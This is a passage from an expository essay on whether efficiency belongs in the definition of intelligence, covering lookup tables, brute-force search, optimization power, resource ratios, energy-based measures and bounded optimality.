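Others reply that an impossible machine shows nothing about real ones. According to McDermott, Copeland and Proudfoot argue that Alan Turing was offering a test for the actual world, where no such table can exist, not a definition that has to hold in every imaginable world. Block answers that he is attacking a definition, and that one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it. Both positions can be right. Shieber grants that Block's machine is conceivable, and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but he argues that passing can still be overwhelming evidence of it. He claims to have shown only that Block's argument against the test fails, not that the test is sufficient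 for intelligence.

Legg and Hutter reject the second premise, saying they "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient", even if it uses a gigantic table. On their measure, a big enough table of AIXI's actions would score higher than any person. But they and Block partly mean different things by "intelligence". Block means having thought or reason at all, and he explicitly sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter measure a degree of ability, and the table could have a great deal of ability without having any thoughts.

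McDermott doubts the second premise for another reason. Suppose that scientists write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by working out results in advance and storing them, and an automatic procedure could keep doing this until only a table was left. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with intelligence, we can't simply dismiss the table, which may be an optimised version of it with a shorter lifespan. This answers the objection that the replies belong to the programmers, since nobody would have thought them up. It is less effective against Block's view that the processing is too elementary, because storing the results in advance removes the processing that made the original program seem intelligent.

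### Efficiency as a sign and as a constituent

People who agree that a small program is more impressive than a huge lookup table can disagree about why. Small size might be evidence of intelligence, as a fever is evidence of infection, in which case a system could be intelligent without being small. Or it might be part of what intelligence is, in which case a huge table could not be intelligent.

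Aaronson describes two ways efficiency could matter, as a sign of intelligence or as part of what intelligence is. Many of Searle's critics argue that if a compact program passed the Turing test, we would have to explain its small size by supposing that it contained representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. In this argument, compactness is a sign of the concepts and capacities that make the program intelligent. But Aaronson notes that the critics' position also suggests a stronger claim, that the program has a mind because its resource use doesn't grow exponentially. Efficiency would then be part of what makes the program intelligent. Aaronson declines to take a position on this claim.

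Two cases help to separate the views. In the first, programmers take a compact, intelligent program and make it repeat every calculation a million times, discarding the copies. If efficiency is only a sign, the padded program is as intelligent as before, since we know that it still contains everything that made the original intelligent. If intelligence consists partly in using few resources, the padding has made the program less intelligent. (A definition that forbids only exponential growth would let it pass.)

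In the second case, which comes from Block, a computer simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. This takes enormous resources, but they need not grow exponentially with the length of the simulation, because simulating a decade means solving the same equations as simulating an hour, only for longer. Block suggests that this computer is arguably not intelligent either. If so, avoiding exponential growth isn't enough for intelligence. Many people will be less sure about this computer than about the lookup table, and Block later told Shieber that he had gone too far in a related case, a robot controlled by a simulation of someone's psychology.

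We can't use Block's lookup table to decide between the two views. It is both huge and mechanically trivial, and our low opinion of it could come from either property.

### Exhaustive search and repeated sampling

Block's table uses an enormous amount of memory and very little computation. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum. An exhaustive search program, which tries every possibility, can be a few lines long and need little memory, but it may take an astronomically long time to run. It therefore satisfies Shieber's limit on storage and Dowe and Hajek's demand for a compact program. A resource limit that excludes both the table and the search program has to cover time as well as memory.

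Aaronson gives an example of what brute-force search misses. Eleven pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. A person sees this at once, but a program that tries every arrangement has to reject 10¹¹ of them. With 1,001 pigeons and 1,000 holes, the number of arrangements is about 10³⁰⁰³. Aaronson notes that the logic-solving programs of the time also took an exponential number of steps on this problem, because they did not detect the overall reason it has no solution.

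An ordinary computer can easily run the smaller search, so nobody can dismiss it as physically impossible. If only results count, the program deserves as much credit as the person for solving the ten-hole problem. It deserves none if averting the explosion is part of intelligence, however fast its computer. Block would presumably also call the program unintelligent, but because its processing is elementary, not because it uses so much computation. On the sign view, the right answer is poor evidence of intelligence once we know how the program found it.

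Legg and Hutter remark that chess can largely be reduced to brute-force search, and that memory and arithmetic tasks, once considered hallmarks of human intelligence, no longer meaningfully test a machine's intelligence. This is consistent with defining intelligence by results, because a system's method is evidence of how well it will do on other tasks. A program that wins at chess by brute force may be useless at everything else. A test can therefore penalise brute force, as the ARC-AGI puzzle tests do, without making efficiency part of the definition of intelligence.

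A language model that samples thousands of answers and keeps the best is a harder case. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, 5,000 of them have a more than 99% chance of including at least one correct answer. This resembles brute force, except that the model samples from a much narrower range of answers. If the only correct answer is a particular string of 100 characters, random typing would need about 10¹⁴³ attempts on average, while the model needs about 1,000.

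If a system picks out the correct answer itself, for example by checking each step of a proof, that selection is part of its ability. If an examiner picks it out with an answer key, the system is more like Jones at the chessboard. Even a random guesser would then succeed on a multiple-choice question, given enough attempts.

Suppose the system checks its answers itself, and a second model gives the same answers at the first attempt. Legg and Hutter's definition ranks the two equally, provided the extra time doesn't reduce the reward. If efficiency is part of intelligence, the second model is more intelligent, and much more so if the measure is achievement per unit of computation. If efficiency is only a sign of intelligence, the second model's success is better evidence that it grasps the problem well, but further evidence could overturn that judgement, such as a finding that it had memorised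 the answers.

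## Intelligence as results divided by resources used

A ratio definition needs one number for what a system achieves and another for the resources it uses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed such a definition in 2008. He measured achievement by what he calls optimization power.

### Optimization power

A system with goals prefers some outcomes to others. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts the outcomes that are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it brought about. He then divides by the number of possible outcomes, which gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Optimization power expresses that chance in bits:

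optimization power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the best 1 of 1,024 is worth 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An outcome in the best 1 of a million is worth about 20 bits. Each extra bit means the system hit a target half the size.

In a follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why he does not use average utility. Utilities are numbers that express how much a system values each outcome. Adding 3 to all of them, or multiplying them all by 5, changes none of the system's preferences, so the numbers can't be compared between systems with different goals. Bits avoid this problem because they depend only on how the system ranks the outcomes and how many outcomes there are.

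Bits measure how rare an outcome is, not how valuable it is or how hard it is to reach. A reader of Yudkowsky's posts compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can produce it. The second is to output ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Many more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people find the short program without effort. For a mind that tried outputs at random and learned only whether each had passed, the first task would be harder.

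Random picking is therefore the baseline, but others are possible. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) allows any default probabilities for the outcomes, such as their probabilities if the system did nothing. The same result can be worth many bits against one default and almost none against another.

Optimization power also depends on more than intelligence. A gift of ten billion dollars would increase a person's optimization power without making them more intelligent. Yudkowsky distinguishes the two, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires a system to work in many domains and use its resources well.

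### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. He wanted to count resources partly because of natural selection. It has produced eyes, wings and brains, so it has great optimization power, but it had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, the opportunity to run 10⁴⁴ experiments. He thinks human engineers with the same opportunities would have made far better products, and he doesn't want a definition under which evolution counts as equally intelligent.

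Luke Muehlhauser restated the proposal in *What is Intelligence?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He considers two agents that are about equally able to shape the world to their preferences, one of which needs far more resources. The agent that needs fewer seems to be optimizing more intelligently, so he suggests that intelligence could mean "optimization power divided by resources used". He uses "optimization power" to mean Legg and Hutter's idea of achieving goals in many environments and, unlike Yudkowsky, does not measure it in bits.

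Muehlhauser's example only partly supports his definition. Like Lawrence's comparison, it covers only agents that achieve the same amount, and those can be ranked by which uses fewer resources, without any division. Division also assumes that half the result for half the resources is an equally good performance, and the example gives no reason to believe that. Muehlhauser calls his definition imprecise, and in a footnote he suggests a more exact version with "a penalty for resource use", which would not have to be a division.

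### Goertzel's formula

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already published a formula of this type. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defines two measures, and he restates them in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). The first, pragmatic general intelligence, adapts Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. It treats goals separately from environments, and it lets the assessor choose the weights instead of deriving them from program length. The second, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, also divides by resources:

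Π_Eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, |T|) × (η(Q) / Q) × V(π, μ, g, T)

Here π is the agent. The sum covers every environment μ, goal g, interval of time T and amount of resources Q. The environment has weight ν(μ), and the goal has weight γ(g, μ) in that environment. The factor τ is 1 if the interval's length, |T|, is a sensible period for judging the goal, and 0 otherwise. V is the agent's expected total reward in that interval, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources on that goal, in that environment and interval. Without η(Q)/Q and the sum over Q, the formula gives pragmatic general intelligence.

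If an agent always uses the same amount of resources, the last two factors reduce to V/Q, reward per unit of resources. If the amount varies, the formula multiplies the expected reward by the average of 1/Q, and this can favour an agent that often gives up. Suppose that an agent fails half the time after spending one cent, and succeeds the other half after spending $1.99. It spends $1 on average. Its expected reward is 0.5 and its average 1/Q is about 50, so it scores about 25. An agent that always succeeds for $1 scores 1. (This assumes that η includes the cost of failed attempts.)

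Goertzel considers intelligence too open-ended for any single number to capture, and he does not claim that either formula does so. He treats skill at achieving goals as one aspect of intelligence.

### Three systems under different rules

Suppose three systems each attempt the same set of tasks once. System A solves 90% of them at $100 per task, B solves 80% at $1, and C solves 5% at one cent.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranked first |
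|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with no limit on cost | 90% | 80% | 5% | A |
| Percentage points per dollar | 0.9 | 80 | 500 | C |
| Goertzel's V/Q, in dollars | 0.009 | 0.8 | 5 | C |
| Success with a budget of $1 per task | 0% | 80% | 5% | B |
| Value minus cost, if a solved task is worth $10 | −$91 | $7 | $0.49 | B |

The budget row assumes that A achieves nothing with a hundredth of its usual spending. The last row applies one possible penalty for resource use. With this penalty, C ranks first if a solved task is worth less than $1.32, B if it is worth between $1.32 and $990, and A if it is worth more.

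Goertzel also suggests that, instead of dividing, an assessor could treat the use of time, memory and energy as objectives to minimise, alongside the system's goals. A system is then Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. With one kind of cost and one kind of result, the Pareto-optimal systems make up the cost-performance frontier. A, B and C are all on it, since each step up in success costs more. A fourth system that solved 70% of the tasks at $2 each would not be, because B solves more of them for less.

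The frontier shows how many extra resources each gain in success requires. To choose between A, B and C, someone still has to decide whether the gain is worth those resources. A program that does nothing and uses no resources is also on the frontier, so being on it is not much of an achievement in itself.

### Problems with the ratio

By points per dollar, C is the most intelligent of the three systems even though it fails 19 tasks out of 20. A program that gives the same answer to every four-option question will get about a quarter of them right, and its ratio grows without limit as its cost approaches zero. Defenders of the ratio can require a minimum score, but then the choice of minimum largely determines the winner. B comes first if the minimum is 50%, and A comes first if it is 85%.

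Ratios also depend on how long a system runs, because results rarely grow in proportion to resources. For example, a program that makes one random guess achieves about 1.4 bits of optimization power on average. If it makes 1,024 guesses and keeps the best, it achieves about 11 bits. Its bits per guess have fallen from 1.4 to 0.01, although its method has not changed. Or suppose that each time a developer triples a system's resources, the system achieves twice as much. After ten rounds it achieves 1,024 times as much as before, but its intelligence as measured by the ratio is less than 2% of what it was.

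The choice of resource can reverse a ranking. If A runs on many machines at once and takes a minute per task, while B takes an hour and C a day, A ranks first and C last in points per minute. Changing the unit from dollars to cents doesn't affect the ranking, since it multiplies every ratio by the same factor, but moving the zero point of the score can. If each solved task earns a point and each failure loses one, the average scores are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and −0.9 for C, and B now has the most points per dollar. To use Goertzel's formula, an assessor must also decide how much memory is equivalent to a second of computing, because the formula combines memory, time and energy in the single number Q.

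### Hanson's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's proposal as soon as it appeared. He said that "dividing by the resources used" makes little sense, and that Yudkowsky should think in terms of a production function, which describes how output depends on inputs. For a chess program, the output might be playing strength and the inputs thinking time, memory and training games. An economist can then ask how much playing strength would rise if one input increased a little and the others stayed the same.

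The figures for A, B and C give only one point on each system's production function, so they don't show what B could do with $100 per task or what C could do with $1. If B could solve 95% of the tasks with $100 each, it would beat A for the same money. With $1 per task, C could make a hundred attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success and C could recognise a correct answer, it would solve more than 99% of the tasks. If C can only ever solve the same 5%, the extra attempts would add nothing. The ratio calculated from C's original figures is the same in either case.

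Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources is "a very naive method". In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but he thinks the second is probably better designed. The extra 40 bits mean that it hits a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computation.

But he doubted that production functions would do better. The effect of a small increase in an input is also a ratio, of extra output to extra input, and he asked whether that was much less naive. He also pointed out that division needs interchangeable units, like processor cycles, and that ideas and memories aren't interchangeable. If someone writes a unique essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories, it is unclear how much resource they have used. Economists can often add up unlike things at their market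 prices, but those prices depend on the judgement of the people who set them. We can't use an economy's own prices to measure how intelligent it is, since a more capable system might value the same resources differently.

It is also hard to interpret a mind's trade-offs between resources from outside. If a mind would give up one unit of memory to get two units of processing, memory may really be twice as valuable, or the mind may be half as good at using processing. Yudkowsky wanted to recognise intelligence without assuming which was true.

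He ended up with a weaker claim, that one system is more intelligent than another if it performs better with the same resources. He accepted that this might give only a partial ordering, in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked. This is close to Hanson's position, because comparing two systems with the same resources means comparing their production functions at the same inputs. It also fits the cost-performance frontier, which leaves A, B and C unranked when we have only one result for each.

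Hanson was right about division, but as Yudkowsky argued, a production function does not define intelligence. It describes how a system's output changes with its inputs, but someone still has to specify which part of that relationship is the system's intelligence.

### Whether optimization power already includes costs

Dividing optimization power by resources used would be unnecessary if the measure already accounted for those resources. Participants in a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, disagreed about whether it does. One critic argued that Yudkowsky's definition doesn't account for limited resources, so exhaustive search gets the highest possible score. A defender answered that the definition measures the outcome a system achieves, so if someone will destroy an AI in a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year searching, its optimization power is zero.

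The critic replied that exhaustive search would then get one score when given ten minutes and another when given ten years. The defender agreed, but saw no problem as long as the score applies to a complete system, including its code, hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm alone. The critic conceded that the original objection mostly failed.

The defender's argument, like the reply open to Legg and Hutter, works only for resource use that affects the outcome. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI whose only goal is to prevent a coin from landing heads. It vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its efforts to check that the coin is gone. By Yudkowsky's definition, the AI has exerted at most about one bit of optimization power, and a person who pocketed the coin would have done equally well. This measure leaves out almost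 all the resources the AI used. Yudkowsky distinguished power from efficiency when he described a program that plays perfect checkers as "maximally powerful (if not maximally efficient)".

Some accounts confuse optimization with intelligence. An entry in the LessWrong Wiki describes optimization itself as inversely proportional to the resources used. Dividing by resources again to get intelligence would count them twice. A milder form of double counting occurs when a slow program loses on time, since the loss reduces its bits of optimization and the extra computation increases the divisor.

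### Energy per unit of intelligence

More recent proposals use energy or power as the resource, which gives the denominator a physical unit. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, divide a language model's accuracy by the average power its processor draws. To find out whether fairly small models on local machines could take over work from data centres, they tested more than 20 models on about a million queries. Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt for the best local combination of model and hardware rose 5.3-fold.

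Accuracy per watt ignores how long an answer takes, because a watt is a rate of energy use, while a joule is an amount. Measured per joule, the improvement was 18-fold, because newer hardware also finishes sooner. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 by either measure, but hardware's contribution rose from 1.7 per watt to 5.9 per joule. The choice of unit determines whether models or hardware appear to have contributed more. It mattered less for comparing systems, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that they ranked the same by both measures. They also report success rates separately. These rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, which shows that the ratio did not improve merely because the systems used fewer resources.

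Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, develops a theory of such ratios. He takes a simplified version of universal intelligence, I, which is a weighted sum of scores on a finite list of tasks, and divides power P by it:

Φ = P / I

A lower Φ is better. Perrier then looks for the lowest possible value. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least a fixed amount of heat, c, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If a system carries out N irreversible operations (operations that destroy information, such as overwriting memory) in a time τ, and its hardware uses F times the theoretical minimum energy, its power is FNc/τ. Perrier assumes that intelligence can be at most proportional to the number of these operations, so that I ≤ αN. Dividing the power by the largest possible I cancels N and leaves

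Φ ≥ cF / (ατ)

The bound depends heavily on this assumption. Perrier justifies it by arguing that planning requires a system to merge possible histories and overwrite memories, but he says it is unclear how far this applies. Since α is the most intelligence a system can get from one operation, we can learn little from the bound without an independent estimate of α.

The objections to ratios also apply to this version. A system like C would still rank first if its electricity use were as low as its price, and Perrier notes that specialised systems can achieve a lower Φ but lose flexibility. Energy is a common unit for computation on different machines, but it leaves out training data and human effort, and someone still has to choose how to weight the tasks.

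Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, avoids some of these problems by comparing systems only when they have the same score. His measure of improvement, Γ, is the number of irreversible operations the old system needs divided by the number the new one needs. He counts the energy used to train or adapt the new system separately and calculates how many uses it takes to save that much energy. Suppose the old system uses 10 joules per query, Γ is 5, and the new system needs 1 joule after each query to reset itself. The new system then uses 3 joules per query and saves 7. If adapting it took 7,000 joules, it saves that much after 1,000 queries. If each reset took 8 joules or more, the new system would never save any energy.

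Perrier also requires the saving to continue as the set of tasks grows without limit. This excludes a finite lookup table, because its stored answers cover a shrinking share of the tasks. The rule would exclude Block's conversation machine if the tasks included conversations of every length, but not if the test always lasted an hour, because the table would then be complete.

Comparing only systems with equal scores prevents a nearly useless system from winning just because it uses few resources. But the method then can't rank A, B and C, because no two of them solve the same share of tasks.

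## Intelligence as the best use of a limited machine

We can hold the machine constant and measure how well a program uses it, instead of comparing systems that have equal scores. Any machine can do only so much computing before the world around it changes, and we judge the program against the best that any program could do on that machine within that limit. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s on how people and firms make decisions.

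### From Simon and Good to four standards

Economists usually assumed that people and firms maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Simon objected that real people have limited time and ability to deliberate, and he proposed studying "bounded rationality" instead. His best-known example is satisficing, which means looking at options until one meets a preset standard, called the aspiration level, and then taking it. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes a satisficer who needs a hotel for a conference. She wants a room under $150, within five miles, with three stars and breakfast, and she books the first one that qualifies. She may miss an excellent $100 room six miles away, but she spends little time searching.

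Satisficing doesn't show whether another method would have served her better. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard, "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian thought it unclear what an agent was supposed to maximise over, and in 1995 they separated four standards that people had tended to conflate.

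A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, at the moment the action is needed. No real agent can do this outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. An essay published by Edge, a website for scientists' essays, gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull the person away isn't much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

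Calculative rationality is a weaker standard, which an agent meets if it eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet it even if it finds the right move long after its time has run out. Russell and Subramanian thought that AI researchers had mostly aimed at this standard and then tried to speed up their programs. They doubted that such programs were good starting points.

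Metalevel rationality is an interpretation of Good's proposal. Before each move, a metalevel-rational chess program runs the series of computations that leads to the best move, out of all the series that would finish in time. But finding that series is often harder than choosing the move, and the standard doesn't count the computation needed to find it.

Bounded optimality judges whole programs instead of single moves or single trains of thought, so it leaves no step of the computation uncounted. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better.

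### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian write the definition as

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the average value obtained when program l runs on machine M in those environments, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest V. Delay affects V because the environment keeps changing while the program computes. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts.

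At least one program always meets this standard, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with eight megabytes (2²⁶ bits) of program memory. It can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Far fewer play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules, though nobody knows which. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) says he wanted a definition that "would necessarily have a solution". No program can get the top score for universal intelligence, because only AIXI gets it and AIXI is uncomputable.

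An attainable standard also fits the principle that "ought implies can", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* discusses. If no program can play perfect chess on a given computer, it is odd to fault a program for playing imperfectly.

Judging programs instead of actions can change what counts as playing well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both betrayed. When players with unlimited memory know how many rounds they will play, the only stable outcome is betrayal in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that an essentially cooperative outcome is also stable when memory is limited, specifically when each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential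 in the number of rounds.

### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian worked out a small case to show that they could construct bounded-optimal programs and prove them optimal. A mail-sorting machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several neural networks for reading postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. The machine scores 1 for a letter in the right bin and 0 for one in the wrong bin, and it can reject a letter it cannot read reliably. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When time runs out, the machine uses the result from the most accurate network that has finished.

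If the arrival time of the next letter is known exactly, the best program is one network, the most accurate that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program is again one network, the one with the highest accuracy minus time penalty. A list of several networks becomes useful when the time available is unknown.

Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A quick network takes two seconds and is right 60% of the time, while a slow one takes six seconds and is right 90% of the time. The quick network finishes before the letter arrives with probability 0.8, so running it alone is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Running the slow one alone is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the machine runs the quick network and then the slow one, it has only the quick answer if the letter arrives between two and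 eight seconds, and the slow answer if it arrives later. This program is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54, more than either network alone.

With 40 networks there are about a trillion lists to compare, even after excluding those that run a more accurate network before a less accurate one. Russell and Subramanian prove that building the list step by step finds the best one in time proportional to n²L, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. If the networks take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, n²L is about 1.3 million.

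They also simulated a sorter with 40 such networks. Letters arrived at random, and accuracy rose with running time along an assumed curve. The best list and the best single network both did the most useful work per second at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the list did about 7% better on the same hardware. The list also handled greater variation in arrival times better than the single network.

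The proofs establish only that a program is the best list of the networks supplied, so a different kind of program might use the same chips better. Russell and Subramanian partly address this by letting the machine learn its networks from examples. If each learned network is within 0.01 of the best possible one with the same running time, and the machine estimates their accuracy to within 0.01, the program it builds is at most 0.03 worse than the best.

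### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile because a program can stop being optimal when another program saves a single instruction, and may be optimal again on a slightly different processor. Computer scientists avoid this problem with running times by ignoring constant factors. They care whether the time to sort a list of n items grows like n log n or like n², but ignore the speedup from a faster way to multiply by two.

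Russell and Subramanian apply the same tolerance to agents. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀. Here kM is the same machine made k times as fast, or given k times as much memory, and V* is the lowest value that the program achieves in any environment of complexity n. In other words, the program would match any rival in hard enough environments if only it had a somewhat better machine. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program k times as long, because extra time would change the problem. A mail sorter that took four times as long would still be reading one letter when the next arrived.

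The tolerance allows one program to work for any deadline. The program runs the best method for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on, and keeps its latest answer. On a machine four times as fast, it never does worse than a program designed for the actual deadline and run on the original machine. If the deadline comes after ten seconds, for instance, the fast machine has done 40 seconds' worth of the original machine's work. That is enough to finish the first five methods, which take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 seconds, so its answer comes from a method designed for 16 seconds rather than ten.

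A factor of four is reasonable if it removes the need to know the deadline. But the definition allows k to be any fixed number, and Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous".

### Time-limited AIXI

Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI shows how large a constant factor in computing time can be. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* sets a limit l on the length of a program in bits and a limit t on its computing time per cycle. The ideal agent would take at most t per cycle and be at least as intelligent as every program within both limits. Such an agent may not exist, so Hutter aims for one that takes a constant multiple of t.

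The agent follows the best program within the limits. To allow the comparison, each program must output an estimate of its reward along with the action it recommends. A program could be chosen just because its estimate is too high, so the agent admits only programs for which it can find a proof, up to a certain length, that they never overestimate their reward. In each cycle, it runs every admitted program for time t and takes the action with the highest estimate. Judged by these estimates, the agent is at least as intelligent as any program it admits.

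There are about 2^l programs to run, so each cycle takes time proportional to 2^l × t. A limit of 100 bits, enough for about twelve characters of ordinary computer text, allows about 10³⁰ programs. If each took a microsecond, the agent would need about 40 million billion years to choose one action. Before its first action, it also has to check every possible proof, which typically takes much longer. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the factor 2^l "unreasonably large" and concedes that the guarantee omits programs that act well but can't justify their actions with a provable estimate. These presumably include most neural networks.

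Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, removes AIXItl's limit on program length. He replaces the usual model of the environment with programming languages in which every program eventually stops, and proves that the resulting agent is computable. But computability only guarantees that an answer arrives eventually. Far fewer policies are what Russell and Subramanian call "feasible", meaning that a machine can produce the behaviour at the right time.

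The guarantee for time-limited AIXI resembles asymptotic bounded optimality with k around 2^l. An agent can therefore be proven as good as any rival up to a constant factor and still be only an exhaustive search. Including a time limit in an agent's definition doesn't ensure that the agent uses its time well.

### The value of a computation

A program that uses its time well has to decide which computations are worth doing. Russell proposes doing those expected to improve the final decision fastest, an approach he calls rational meta-reasoning. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the value of the time and other resources the computation uses.

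A chess program might estimate that move A is certainly worth 0.6, while move B has a 20% chance of being worth 0.9 and an 80% chance of being worth 0.4, an average of 0.5. Without further computation, it should play A. If it could compute B's true value, it would switch to B one time in five, raising its expected result to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. The computation is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.06. A computation that couldn't change the choice of move would be worth nothing, however much it revealed about the position. Russell points out that people don't bother to work out how they would win if a strong opponent made a stupid reply. As far as we can tell, a human player examines at most a few dozen lines of play out of billions.

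The same reasoning tells a program when to stop. Suppose its chance of solving a problem after t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/10), success is worth 1, and each second costs 0.02. Its net value is

1 − e^(−t/10) − 0.02t

Running for another second is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is rising faster than 0.02 per second. The chance rises at 0.1 × e^(−t/10) per second, which falls to 0.02 when e^(−t/10) = 0.2, so the best time to stop is t = 10 × ln 5, or about 16 seconds. On a machine twice as fast, the chance of success is 1 − e^(−t/5), and the best time to stop is 5 × ln 10, or about 11.5 seconds.

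| Speed of machine | Best time to stop | Chance of success | Net value | Computation done, in seconds of the original machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 0 s | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Original | 16.1 s | 80% | 0.48 | 16.1 |
| Double | 11.5 s | 90% | 0.67 | 23.0 |
| Four times | 7.5 s | 95% | 0.80 | 30.0 |

A faster machine should think for less time but do more computation. The double-speed machine stops almost five seconds earlier and still does 43% more work. Under a ratio definition, the best program would instead make the shortest attempt possible, because success per second is highest at the beginning.

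In psychology, Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use this kind of trade-off to explain how people think. They look for the heuristic, or rule of thumb, h that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost]

among all the heuristics that a human brain can carry out. The first term is the expected value of the judgement or decision, and the second is the expected cost of the time and mental resources it takes. The cost arises because a person who spends attention on one decision has less left for others. Lieder and Griffiths describe a method in five steps. A researcher states the problem that some part of the mind solves, proposes a set of basic mental operations and their costs, finds the best procedure built from those operations, and compares its predictions with people's behaviour. The last step is to revise the assumptions if the predictions are wrong, and then to repeat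 the process or stop.

For some problems, satisficing is the best use of a limited machine. If examining each option uses resources, the best policy can be to take the first option above a certain level. The theory now gives a way to set that level, which was missing from Simon's account.

Software agents face the same trade-off. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of AI agents built on large language models. An operating system can stop a program at a preset limit, but it has no way to represent whether the program's goal is worth another hour of computing.

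### Deciding how long to think

Working out the value of a computation itself takes computation, so a program that does this before every step may spend more time choosing computations than running them.

Thorstad illustrates the problem with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The options seem to be amounts of money, but the saver can also choose a method for deciding on an amount, so the full problem seems to include that choice too. The saver can then deliberate about how to choose a method, and there is no obvious place to stop adding levels. Each added level also makes the problem less like one that a person with limited time could face.

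Some philosophers answer that the saver should stop at some level and settle for a good enough choice. Thorstad replies that satisficing doesn't end the regress, because the saver still has to set an aspiration level and decide which options to look at first, and people can deliberate about those choices too.

Russell argues that designers should ask which program would do best on average, because a limited system can't always work out the best action at each moment. For such a system, that question becomes "what should I do if I can't calculate what I should do?", which he says has no answer. The designer therefore compares complete programs, and the best one needs no further justification as it runs. If it reasons about its own computation, that takes machine time, and V already includes the consequences. For people, Lieder and Griffiths attribute most of the designer's role to evolution,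 childhood development and learning.

This answer works for the definition, because a finite set of programs has a best member whether or not anyone can find it. It works less well as advice to designers, who also have limited time and must decide how long to search for a better program. Russell and Subramanian found a complete solution only for a very simple kind of machine. Lieder and Griffiths accept a version of the same problem. They require a heuristic to be the best only given the limited information that a person and their ancestors have gathered, and they allow that people may need further heuristics for choosing heuristics.

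Bounded optimality also ignores the resources used to design a program, though it accounts for those used to run it. If one designer finds a program overnight and another finds an equally good one after a century of computing, the two programs get the same V.

The definition also assumes that the machine stays the same. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that thinking can change some of the limits on thinking, so an agent optimises those limits too. For example, a person can practise mental arithmetic, and an AI agent with a bank account could rent more processors. We can still apply the definition to the agent's starting machine, as long as V includes the later effects of any upgrade. Whether limited agents would then seek more resources depends on how much the upgrades add and what resources they use up.

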